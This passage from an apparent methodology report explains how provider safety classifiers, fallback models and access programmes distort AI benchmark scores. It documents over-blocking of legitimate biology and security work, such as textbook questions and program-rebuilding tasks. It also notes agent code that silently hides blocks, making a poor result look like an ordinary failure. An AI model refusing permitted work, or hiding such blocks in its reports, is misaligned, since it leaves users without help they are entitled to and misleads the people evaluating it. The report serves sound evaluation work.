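Retries also affect what counts as a failure. If a tester allows an agent three retries, Inspect reports an error only after four consecutive blocks at the same step. The built-in agent `deepagent` allows three retries by default, while the simpler `react` allows none. Two testers running the same items with the same settings could therefore record different numbers of failures if they chose different agents.

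When a fallback model answers, Inspect records which model the tester requested and which one replied. A column in its results viewer shows how many of these switches occurred on each item, and the tester can use it to select, for example, every item with more than two. A companion tool, Inspect Scout, can search large sets of logs for individual switches.

The record may not include the reason for the switch. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's API doesn't report the category of the original block once a fallback model has answered. Anthropic's current documentation does show a category, in the marker that separates the two models' text. The example Bricken and colleagues published in June lacks this field, so Anthropic seems to have added it later. A tester who needs to separate biology blocks from cybersecurity blocks should check the raw replies for the category.

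### Batch jobs, agents and later turns

Testers often submit large benchmarks as batch jobs, in which the provider processes thousands of requests and returns the results together. Anthropic's batch service reports a blocked item as "succeeded", so a batch with no reported failures can still contain any number of blocks. Testers can find them by checking the stop reason on each item.

Automatic fallback isn't available in batches. Anthropic's API returns an error for any batch item with fallback turned on, while Inspect ignores the setting and prints a warning. A tester who tries a few items live and then runs the full test as a batch may get fallback answers in the trial and blocks in the full run.

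An agent's error handling can hide a filter block completely. Programmers often wrap a call to a model in code that catches any error and carries on, so that one bad connection doesn't crash the program. If the agent runs inside the same program as Inspect, this code also catches the error that Inspect raises for a block. The agent may then skip the step, finish with a poorer answer and leave a log that looks like an ordinary failure. Inspect avoids this problem for agents that it runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, because it fails the item whatever the agent does with the error.

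Many agents also hand parts of a task to subagents, which make their own requests. Anthropic warns that the fallback setting doesn't carry over to model calls from inside a tool. If one subagent is blocked, it switches to the weaker model while the others stay on Fable 5. The final answer can then combine work from two models or lack the blocked subagent's part. Anthropic advises developers to log every block and every fallback answer as separate events and monitor the difference between the two counts.

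OpenAI's monitor for agents works in the background while the agent acts. *Misalignment monitoring* explains that it can stop a conversation after some output has arrived, with the code `misalignment_policy_violation`, and that earlier actions stay in place. An agent may have finished the task before the error appears. The monitor doesn't cover the Chat Completions API, and on the Responses API it stops a conversation only if the request uses certain methods of keeping context, so the same agent could finish an item through one interface and fail it through the other.

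Sticky routing makes fallback answers harder to find. Replies sent straight to the fallback model have no fallback marker, because no model declined them. In the example of ten linked questions with a block on the third, a search for markers finds one fallback answer, while the usage records show eight if the routing holds. In those records, a sticky reply has a `fallback_message` entry but no entry for the model the tester requested. Inspect logs it like any other fallback, but with an empty list of handoffs.

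Streaming can also cause an answer to be attributed to the wrong model. The opening message names the model that starts the answer. If a filter triggers partway through and another model takes over, a harness that saved the first name would credit Fable 5 with text that Opus 4.8 finished. The usage record at the end of the stream has the correct information.

### Evidence when the labels are missing

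Old logs may contain only text and timings, and some gateways strip out other details. A tester can still look for indirect signs of a block, though each sign could have another cause.

**Response time** is the weakest of these signs. An empty reply that arrives almost at once may mean that the prompt was blocked or that the connection failed. A slow reply from OpenAI may only mean that the answer went through extra checks and passed. With Anthropic's fallback, the wait for the first word includes the time spent on the declined attempt, so a delay can be a sign of a switch, but busy servers also cause delays.

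Response times can at least help a tester decide where to look. In February 2026, a programmer using OpenAI's Codex noticed that it had become much slower and turned on detailed logging. The log, posted in the Hacker News thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, listed GPT-5.2 in the model field. This confirmed that a different model had answered, but not why.

**Token counts** are more informative. Anthropic's usage record still counts the output tokens of a declined attempt when the API has removed its text, so a tester can see that the first model was well into an answer. A count of zero is harder to interpret. In Google's example of an answer blocked for dangerous content, the prompt has 38 tokens and the total is also 38, as though the model had written nothing. A large count with no visible text doesn't prove a block, because private reasoning can use up the token allowance.

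Repeated runs help rule out random faults. In *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search*, a developer describes sending the same prompt several times and getting a recitation stop each time, which made a passing server problem unlikely. But a model that can't do a task also fails it every time. If a model would normally solve an item 60% of the time, the chance of five failures in a row is only about 1% (0.4⁵), so something is probably interfering. If it would normally solve the item 10% of the time, the chance is about 59% (0.9⁵), so five failures are very weak evidence of interference. Repetition is therefore least informative for the hardest items, which are often the ones a capability test is meant to measure.

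**Rewording** tests whether the phrasing caused the failure. If "kill the process" fails and "stop the process" works, a filter may have reacted to the word "kill", but the tested model may also have misread the first version or refused it without a filter. If the reworded item still fails, a filter may be reacting to the topic, or the model may lack the knowledge. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* suggests narrowing a request and leaving out unnecessary detail, but warns that this doesn't guarantee an answer. Removing detail can also make an item easier or turn it into a different question.

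A tester might also run the items through a moderation service such as OpenAI's and treat those with high scores as probably blocked. But a high score shows only that one classifier rated the item as risky, and the API being tested may use a different classifier.

Testers can use a **control model** to check that an item works. If a second model gets the item right in the same harness, the question is solvable and the scorer accepts a correct answer. If an older, weaker model from the same company solves items that the new one fails, it is reasonable to suspect that a filter interfered. This isn't proof, because a new model can be worse than its predecessor at particular tasks. The comparison is most useful when the tester adds items of similar difficulty on harmless subjects. If the new model beats the old one on plant biology but does much worse on virology, a filter is a more plausible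 explanation than ignorance, although a trained tendency to refuse would produce the same pattern.

Several weak signs that agree can justify labelling an item as a probable block, but they can't show what the model would have answered.

### When the filter blocks the grader

A language model that grades a test also has to read the dangerous material, often with the question, the reference answer and the tested model's reply in one prompt. The grader's provider may block that request even though the grader would output only a score.

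*Dual Standards* (2026) compared content moderation in chat apps and APIs. According to Lantern, a site that summarises research findings, the study asked three language models to judge whether one response was more heavily moderated than another. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked every attempt on safety grounds, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o completed all of them. A total failure like this is easy to notice, but a grader that loses one item in twenty could distort a score without anyone realising.

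A correct, detailed answer to a virology question probably triggers a filter more often than a vague or mistaken one, so missing marks may not be random. If the filter blocks the grader mainly on good answers, and the scorer records a missing mark as zero, the test penalises the models that give the best answers.

If a tester switches on Inspect's `fail_on_refusal` for a whole test, it also applies to the grader, but a setting on an individual model overrides the general one. The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of raising an error when the tested agent is blocked while letting the grader decline normally. For measuring capability, it is often more useful to raise an error only when the grader is blocked. The tester may want to count blocks on the tested model as results, but a block on the grader gives no information about that model, so the answer needs a second grader, preferably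 from another company.

Fallbacks can also happen during grading. Inspect includes these in its total for each item, so an item can show a fallback even though Fable 5 wrote the whole answer. The log lists the requested and replacement models for each switch, which usually makes clear whether the grader was involved. If Fable 5 is both the tested model and the grader, fallbacks during answering and grading look identical in that summary, and the tester has to check the individual requests.

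## Safety settings, access programmes and what published scores disclose

Testers can adjust some providers' filters before a test begins, or at least choose what happens after a block. Google lets any customer switch off several of Gemini's filters in the API request. Microsoft requires approval before a customer can turn its filters off, and Anthropic does not let ordinary customers turn its filters off. Two published scores for the same model can therefore come from different deployed systems, and readers can tell only if the testers state their settings.

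### Settings open to any customer

#### Google

The Gemini API has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreak attempts. Each filter estimates the probability that a text is unsafe, and the customer chooses the level at which it blocks. The strictest setting blocks text rated low, medium or high, the next blocks medium and high, and the loosest blocks only high. A further setting, "off", disables the filter. Google sets all five to off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so a tester who keeps the defaults is testing the model without these filters.

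The same setting can work differently on Google Cloud, where API requests by default use both a probability score and a severity score. "Block only high" then blocks a text if either score is high. A passage with a low probability score but a high severity score could therefore pass through the Gemini API and be blocked on Google Cloud. Google's list of thresholds gives the default there as off too, but a sample request further down the same page still labels medium as the default, so it is safer to set every threshold explicitly.

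Google Cloud has two settings that stop its adjustable filters from blocking answers, `OFF` and `BLOCK_NONE`. `OFF` also removes the filters' scores from the reply, so the tester can't see which items a filter would have blocked. `BLOCK_NONE` still returns the scores, but Google doesn't offer it to every customer.

Some of Gemini's protections stay on whatever settings the tester chooses. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers, lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms these protections cover. Tests of dangerous capabilities also cover cyberattacks and weapons, so a Gemini score obtained with "all safety settings off" still measures a filtered system.

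Google doesn't update the adjustable filters on Google Cloud after it releases a model version, so reporting the exact version and the thresholds also identifies those filters. Google makes no such promise there about the protections that customers can't adjust.

#### Microsoft

The default is stricter on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes filters that block violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm of medium or high severity in both prompts and answers. Any customer can make the filters stricter or set them to block only high-severity content. Turning them off requires approval, which Microsoft reserved for "managed customers" at a time when it was accepting no new ones. A 2026 Microsoft guide also limits the off setting to approved customers.

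Loosening these filters may not affect results on a test about viruses or hacking, since neither subject has its own category. Other filters that are on by default could matter more. One detects answers that match publicly available code and could interfere with a programming benchmark whose solutions are already online. Customers can switch it off without approval.

Approved customers can also choose "annotate only", which lets all text through and labels it with a category and a severity. This helps evaluators because a single run gives both the model's answers and a record of what the filter would have blocked.

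Azure settings can also override one another. Each installed copy of a model has a named set of filter rules, which a tester can report. An individual request can replace those rules, except when the prompt contains an image, in which case Azure uses its default filter. A benchmark that mixes text and images could therefore run under two filters. If the tester builds an agent and gives it its own rules, those replace the model's rules completely, so loosening the model's filter without changing the agent's may have no effect.

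#### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's ordinary customers can't adjust the threshold of its classifiers. They can choose what the API does after a block:

- **No fallback.** The block stands. The API does this unless the customer asks for something else.
- **Default fallback.** The API passes the request to the model that Anthropic recommends for that category of block. Some categories have no recommended model, and there the block stands.
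- **Named fallback.** The customer lists up to three models, and the API tries them in order. They must come from a list of permitted models that Anthropic publishes.

A test is easier to reproduce when testers name the fallback models in their own code than when they use Anthropic's default routing. Anthropic doesn't publish the default routing for each model, and its recommendations can change, so a tester can find out which model answered only by reading the replies. Each named model can also have its own thinking settings and output limit, which belong in the report because they can affect the score.

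Claude Haiku 5.5 has no automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers. A tester who wants one must use their own software to send the blocked request to another model.

OpenAI's developer guide to its biology and chemistry checks lists no threshold that customers can set. OpenAI directs customers who need a less restricted service for the life sciences to an access programme.

### Access that requires vetting

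#### Security work

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* reduces cybersecurity blocks for people who can show they do legitimate security work. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real, and independent researchers can apply for it. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and writing attack code, and only organisations qualify. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

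The programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Fable isn't on the list, but Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1. An approved tester could run a security benchmark on both to estimate how much Fable's cybersecurity filter lowers its score. The estimate would be rough because Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked when doing permitted work. The biology filters also stay in place at every tier.

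Several of the programme's conditions affect benchmarking. Members must let Anthropic retain their data unless they have an exemption. By default, they may use the programme only for their own organisation's security work, so a company that tests software for clients needs separate approval. Anthropic is also phasing out API keys, the stored passwords that most test harnesses use. Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access allows keys that expire within seven days, and after that it allows none. The two higher tiers already require members to turn keys off.

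For API customers, approval takes effect only after an administrator assigns it to a particular workspace. The normal filters still apply to tests run from any other workspace.

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, with a lower tier, Blue, and a higher one, Red. Individuals can apply for Blue, but Red is open only to organisations. The tier needed for lighter filtering depends on the model, according to OpenAI:

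| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Lighter filtering | Lighter filtering |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard filtering, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Lighter filtering |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard filtering | Lighter filtering |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Lighter filtering, with a further approval |

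These rules can distort a comparison between versions. A researcher with only Blue access who tests GPT-6 Sol and then GPT-6.2 Sol moves from lighter filtering to standard filtering, so a drop in the security score may not mean that the newer model is less capable.

Daybreak is also off by default after approval, and the tester has to enable it for each request. An approved team could leave out the setting and publish a score from the standard system without noticing.

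#### Biology and chemistry

Vetted access to models with looser biology filters is harder to get. In May 2025, Anthropic was already letting some users it had vetted by hand use models without its classifiers' restrictions. However, it says the Fable models will continue to block professional biology and drug development queries. It is setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and has enrolled the first participants. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, describes the programme as invitation-only.

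OpenAI runs two access programmes. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions with OpenAI service agreements. Members get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks weapons-related answers. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites applications from organisations doing work such as vaccine development, genomics or biosecurity. It lists the approved uses but not which filters change, so a reader would learn little from "tested with trusted access" about the system that produced a biology score.

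Vetting also limits who can check a result. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's main business, customers and the legal environment where it operates. A university in one country may be unable to repeat a test that an approved security firm ran in another, even with the same questions and harness.

These schemes are for customers. Companies arrange unfiltered access for outside evaluators separately.

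### One model under two settings

The most direct way to measure a filter's effect is to run one model with and without it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes such a comparison. The company collected requests for advanced security work, such as chaining several flaws into one attack or getting past a login, and counted how often each model completed them:

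| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue removed the system-level filters from GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing them raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, because the model itself refused nearly everything that the filters no longer stopped. One sample request was for a program to get round the password protection on a Mac and read the browser's stored cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol declined in almost the same words with the filters on and off.

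The increase to 95.0% came with a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on GPT-5.6 Sol and trained both to refuse less and to perform better at specialised security tasks. The table therefore can't show how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability was hidden by its refusals. It also counts whether a model responded to the request, which is easier than writing an attack that works.

The gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench was larger, at 3.7 percentage points. The larger gap is plausible because Terminal-Bench consists mostly of ordinary computer tasks that the model is willing to attempt, so a filter block can make it fail a task it would have solved. On OpenAI's requests, the model mostly refused once the filter was removed. A tester who gains access to a less filtered system still has to count the model's own refusals before treating the new score as a measure of capability.

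### How evaluators report filters and fallbacks

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Fable 5 before its release and published an overall score of 64.9. Alongside the score, it reported that it had run the model at maximum reasoning effort with Opus 4.8 as the fallback (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fable 5 fell back to Opus on about 8% of tasks across the ten tests that made up the score, mostly on scientific questions.

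The average fallback rate hides large differences between tests. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but only 2% on a test of office-style work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Publishing the rate for each test lets readers work out the most that the fallback model could have added to a score. Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, and Opus can have supplied at most 9 of those points. The actual number depends on how many of Opus's answers were right, which Artificial Analysis didn't report.

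In September, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a score of 66, this time using Anthropic's default fallback. It named Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the possible fallback models and reported that fallback supplied about 4% of output tokens. The June figure was a share of tasks, not tokens, so the two figures do not show that the fallback rate halved. A filter that mostly catches short science questions can affect many tasks while the fallback model writes only a small share of the text.

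The two overall scores aren't comparable either, because Artificial Analysis had changed some of the tests in between. Its September article lists Fable 5 at 62 instead of 64.9.

Fable 5's score on Humanity's Last Exam also changed, from 53% in June to 55.5% in the September article, which gives no reason. A different test procedure could explain the increase, but the deployed system had changed too. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that the August update to Fable 5's biology classifier included rewritten rules and retraining. IntuitionLabs puts the resulting drop in biology fallbacks at roughly 85%. By then, blocked biology questions also went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Either change could have raised a score that included fallback answers, and the system was still called "Fable 5".

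Other publications disclose different parts of the setup:

| Publication | Setting or access stated | Share of work affected |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis on Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 as named fallback | About 8% of tasks |
| Artificial Analysis on Fable 5.1 | Default fallback to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 | About 4% of output tokens |
| Agents' Last Exam on Fable 5 | Fallback to Opus 4.8 within Claude Code | About 35% of tasks |
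| OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak tier | Filter blocks not separated from model refusals |
| ARC Prize testing policy | Model, reasoning level, token limits and harness | No rule on reporting it |

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives the figure for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents. The test's evaluators also separated the tasks Fable 5 completed alone from those where Opus helped. Vals AI, another testing company, published separate scores with and without fallback answers.

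Artificial Analysis, OpenAI and ARC Prize don't identify the filter version in these publications. That omission matters more for Fable 5 than for a Gemini model on Google Cloud, where the adjustable filters stay fixed for each model version. ARC Prize publishes model outputs and individual task scores for its public puzzles, so another team can look for blocks that the summary doesn't mention.

### When access terms prevent a test

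The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, tests whether AI systems can work out the rules of unfamiliar abstract puzzles. It keeps some puzzles private because a model that had seen them during training could answer from memory. Testing a commercial model means sending those puzzles to the company's servers, so ARC Prize requires every provider it tests to agree not to retain the data.

Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. So ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model, and said it would publish results if it could test without handing over the questions. Abstract puzzles would probably rarely have triggered a biology or cybersecurity filter, but the terms of access still left readers without a verified score.

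A missing score is easier to interpret than a misleading one because nobody can mistake it for a failure by the model. It can still bias a comparison if a ranking leaves out the models with the strictest terms and readers assume the top entry is the best model available.

The gap didn't last for the Fable line as a whole. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 in November 2026, with 97.72% on the newest version of the test. Anthropic exempts some organisations from its retention rule for Fable and Mythos, which may be how the two sides resolved the problem.

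Keeping test questions private can also change the filtering. Under its cybersecurity checks, OpenAI blocks individual requests only for organisations with a no-retention agreement, so a benchmark owner who insists on one to keep security questions private may see more blocked items than a tester who lets OpenAI keep the data.

### What a published score should state

At a minimum, another team needs the following to repeat a test or to work out why its own result differs:

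1. **The model and the route to it.** This means the exact model version, the developer or cloud company that served it, and the interface. "Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's API" is enough to distinguish it from Fable 5.1 in an app.
2. **The dates of the run.** A second team can no longer recreate Fable 5's June system, but with a date it can see that the biology filter has changed since. If the provider publishes a filter version, that belongs here too.
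3. **Every safety setting.** For Gemini that is the threshold for each category, and for Azure the contents of the filter rules as well as their name. "Default settings" is too vague because defaults change.
4. **The account's access.** The report should name any vetting programme and tier, confirm that the tester enabled it for the requests, and give the data-retention terms.
5. **The fallback.** Readers need to know whether it was off, default or named, which models actually answered, and how much reasoning effort each one used.
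6. **The number of blocks and fallback answers.** These should appear separately for each benchmark and, where possible, each policy category, with the unit (tasks or tokens) stated. Model refusals need their own count.
7. **The treatment of affected items.** The score depends on whether a blocked item counted as a failure, ran again, dropped out of the total or received credit for another model's answer.
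8. **The harness and its limits.** This includes the tools, the maximum output, the number of attempts and the rule for retrying after a block. A record of each item's stop reason and answering model lets others recalculate the score, and the testers can publish it without revealing private or dangerous questions.

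## How often filters block legitimate science and security questions

The number of blocked items doesn't show how many were blocked by mistake. A filter may block a student's question about cell division because it misclassified the question, or a virologist's question because the company has decided not to offer virology through that model. The tester gets no answer in either case, but only the first is a false positive, meaning a block on a request that the company's stated policy allows.

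### Mistakes and deliberate rules

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic calls the blocks on harmless questions false positives there, but its system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, a filter built to block nearly all biology makes hardly any false positives on a biology exam, even if it blocks every question.

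For cybersecurity, Anthropic published a more detailed policy after Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, getting past a login | Block until it can limit access to known professionals |
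| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, incident response, education, reverse engineering of malware | Allow |

Under this policy, the filter correctly blocked nearly every ExploitBench attempt, because writing exploits is high-risk dual use. Blocking a debugging question would be a false positive.

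Low-risk dual use is the least clear category. Anthropic sets the classifier to allow only requests that look very clearly safe. It calls the probably harmless requests that are blocked as a result the "safety margin", and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Blocks inside the margin result from a deliberate setting, but each block of a benign request is still a mistake about that request.

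To measure a false-positive rate, a tester needs to sort the questions by whether the developer's policy allows them before running the test. Otherwise the result depends on who decides afterwards which blocked questions were harmless.

### ProgramBench

The program-rebuilding tasks in *ProgramBench* are legitimate, but they fell into a category that Anthropic blocked. Each of the 200 tasks is based on an open-source project, such as the small data tool jq or the database SQLite. An AI agent gets the project's documentation and compiled program and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. It cannot use the internet or tools that translate the compiled program back into readable code. About 248,000 automatic tests check whether the copies behave like the originals.

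The exercise reveals no secrets, since anyone can download the projects' source code. But attackers use the same skill, and in June Anthropic put the task in a blocked category. A chart in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100%. Under the policy, these blocks don't count as false positives, even though the work they stopped was harmless.

The policy wasn't entirely consistent. Anthropic's later list treats reverse engineering of malware as benign, though that also involves working out what a compiled program does. If both documents are read literally, a user could reverse-engineer a virus but not rebuild a text-search tool. Anthropic may have changed the policy between the two documents.

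By September, Anthropic was publishing ProgramBench scores for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The newer model's filters still block searches for weaknesses in compiled programs, a technique Anthropic regards as more often used by attackers. ProgramBench tasks don't require finding weaknesses, so an agent can do most of the work without triggering that filter.

### A test with textbook questions

In June 2026, an anonymous tester measured how Fable 5's filters responded to ordinary coursework. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, with fifteen from each of eight subjects. A script sent each question to Fable 5 in a separate session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and asked for only the letter of the answer. Opus 4.8 got the same questions as a control.

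The filters blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered every one, which shows that the questions and the script worked.

| Subject | Questions blocked | Range of true rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 78–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45–92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32–84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27–79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
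| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |

The blocked questions included one each on natural selection in giraffes, how cells use the energy of electrons, and the number of phases in a chemical mixture. Each block produced an error message about Anthropic's usage policy, so the tester could count the blocks without interpreting any answers.

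The last column gives the standard 95% confidence interval, which is wide because fifteen questions is a small sample. If the filter blocks 22% of computer security questions, each question has a 78% chance of getting through, and all fifteen get through about 2.4% of the time (0.78¹⁵). That is unlikely but possible, so 0 blocked out of 15 doesn't rule out a filter that blocks one such question in five. Combining the three subjects unrelated to any safeguard gives a narrower range, since 0 blocked out of 45 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

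The tester emphasized that the filter blocked more high-school biology questions than virology questions, and concluded that it couldn't distinguish coursework from research. The evidence for a difference between the two subjects is weak. Four of the thirty questions got through, all in virology. If those four had been distributed at random among the thirty, they would all have landed in the same subject about 10% of the time. The evidence that the filter blocked introductory biology heavily is much stronger, because even the low end of the estimated range for the block rate is 78%.

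According to Anthropic's account from August, almost all biology was blocked on purpose, so fifteen out of fifteen is roughly what one would expect. The tester had described the result as a misfire.

The ranges in the table were also calculated as if the questions were a random sample, but the tester took the first fifteen in each subject and ran them at a single point in time. The work is anonymous, but its description lists the questions, results and script so that others can repeat it. Its greatest limitation is its age, because Anthropic has since updated both the cybersecurity and biology classifiers.

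### Changes from June to November

After US export controls took Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic brought it back on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the classifier blocked over 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak that had prompted the controls. Anthropic designed the classifier to stop attacks, so users had no reason to expect fewer mistaken blocks.

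Anthropic meant its August biology update to reduce mistakes, and expected far fewer fallbacks on everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and on biology in an educational context. So many of the 43 textbook questions would probably get through today. But the company still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design.

The 85% drop in biology fallbacks after the update doesn't apply equally to every user. If 85 of 100 blocked biology requests came from people asking about their health or homework and 15 came from professional researchers, a new classifier that let through only the 85 everyday requests would reduce fallbacks by 85%, but the researchers would notice no change.

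Opus 5, which Anthropic released between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, has lighter filters. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5's cybersecurity requests fall back less often than Fable 5's, and Anthropic lets it answer biology questions itself because it considers the model less dangerous in that field. Anthropic adjusts filters to how dangerous it thinks each model is, so a newer model's filters may be stricter or looser.

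A more capable model can need a wider safety margin, which offsets improvements in its classifier. This happened with Fable 5.1. For the September system card, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older Opus models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and checked how much of this work each newer model's filters would block. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly less than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's, because Anthropic had kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, which is better at cyberattacks. For biology, Anthropic kept the safeguards from Fable 5.

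This method comes closer to measuring the false-positive rate than counting all blocks does, because it starts from requests that should get through. But the result depends on how accurately the language model sorted the sessions and on what people asked older models to do.

In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 with what it calls strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and pointed researchers in both fields to expanded verification programmes for Mythos. The textbook test and the system card comparison predate that release, so neither shows how often Fable 5.2 blocks legitimate questions.

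### LatchBio's test of Fable 5.1

The most extensive outside measurement comes from LatchBio, which makes software for biologists. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5.1, LatchBio published results from 10,552 trajectories, each a complete attempt by the model at one task. The tasks covered biological data analysis, therapy development, and biosecurity.

Most of the results were refusals. Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks on TxBench-PP, a therapeutics benchmark. It completed none of the long, multi-step tasks and hardly any tasks on LatchBio's biosecurity benchmarks. LatchBio saw better reasoning in individual answers than in Opus 5's, but with so few tasks answered, it could hardly compare the two models' scores.

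The refusals followed the subject of the task:

- **Almost always refused:** work on pathogens, such as how viruses escape immunity, how microbes resist drugs, and how a pathogen adapts to a new host.
- **Often refused:** interpretation of the human genome, such as what extra copies of a gene mean for a disease, or how a genetic variant affects a patient's response to a drug.
- **Seldom or never refused:** writing data-processing code, choosing a statistical test, counting single-letter differences between genomes, and questions about laboratory animals such as mice and zebrafish.

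Anthropic intends to block much of this. Its help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 describes the safeguards as intentionally broad, and Anthropic lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the dual-use subjects that may fall back. The 93 unanswered tasks on TxBench-PP may therefore include few false positives by Anthropic's definition. Blocking the genome questions is more likely to be a mistake, since doctors and geneticists routinely interpret variants and LatchBio saw no clear risk in the questions.

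#### Immediate and mid-analysis blocks

On the biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came almost at once, so LatchBio suspected that the classifier screening the input had caused them. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had started work. It had typically written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands before the block.

LatchBio concluded that the data probably set off many of these blocks. In 40% of the mid-analysis cases, the model had opened an .h5ad file, which biologists use for measurements from individual cells. A tester who screened only the wording of the questions would miss a large part of the problem, because a question might ask for a routine statistical comparison while the file is full of gene names.

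A block in the middle of an analysis also wastes more than the single request lost to an immediate block, because it discards earlier work that may have been correct. LatchBio recommends turning on a fallback model to save the progress, which suits a working biologist better than someone trying to measure Fable 5.1 alone.

#### The effect of the harness

LatchBio ran the tasks in two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and another called Pi. Fable 5.1 refused more often in Pi on every benchmark, even though the model, the tasks and the company's policy were the same in both. The gap was widest on SpatialBench-Verified, a set of tasks on data about where in a tissue each gene is active. The refusal rate there was 49.3% in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code.

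LatchBio didn't identify the cause. One plausible explanation is that the filters read everything a harness puts into the conversation, including its standing instructions and command output, and two harnesses can present the same file very differently. A tester can't rely on one harness to always cause fewer blocks, because with Opus 5 the pattern reversed outside the biosecurity benchmarks, where Claude Code caused more refusals than Pi.

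LatchBio also counted the filter's blocks and the model's own refusals together. The sudden stops in the middle of an analysis look like filter blocks, but the model itself could have refused in some of the other cases.

### Why the rate over all traffic is a poor guide

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure covers every fallback, including the ones Anthropic intends, so it limits the total disruption without giving a false-positive rate. It is also an average over everyone who uses the model, and benchmarks produced very different figures in the same month:

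| Use of Fable 5 in June 2026 | Unit | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's overall index | Tasks | About 8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Trials | 20.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks | About 35% |
| Textbook questions | Questions | 36% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Questions | Nearly 100% |

The Terminal-Bench figure comes from Anthropic, and the Vals AI figure appears in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. The textbook test had found no blocks in computer security, so Vals AI's result also shows that the block rate within a subject depends heavily on which questions are asked.

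These figures don't contradict one another. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of biology requests and 0.5% of everything else. The overall rate then depends on how much of the traffic is biology:

- If 2% of requests concern biology, as might be true of ordinary office use, the filter blocks 2.3% of them in total (0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 0.5%).
- In a general science test with 30% biology questions, it blocks about 27%.
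- In a virology test, it blocks 90%.

The same effect appears in the textbook test, where the 36% depends on the tester's decision to weight all eight subjects equally. Without mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, the 43 blocks would be 57% of the remaining 75 questions. With only biology, chemistry, medicine and virology, they would be 72% of 60. All three percentages are correct, but a reader learns little from any of them without the list of subjects.

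#### Session length and the unit counted

Longer sessions are also more likely to be interrupted. A 1% chance of a block on each request would interrupt about 40% of 50-request jobs but only 4.9% of five-request chats, so the share of ordinary chats interrupted is a poor guide to long agent tasks.

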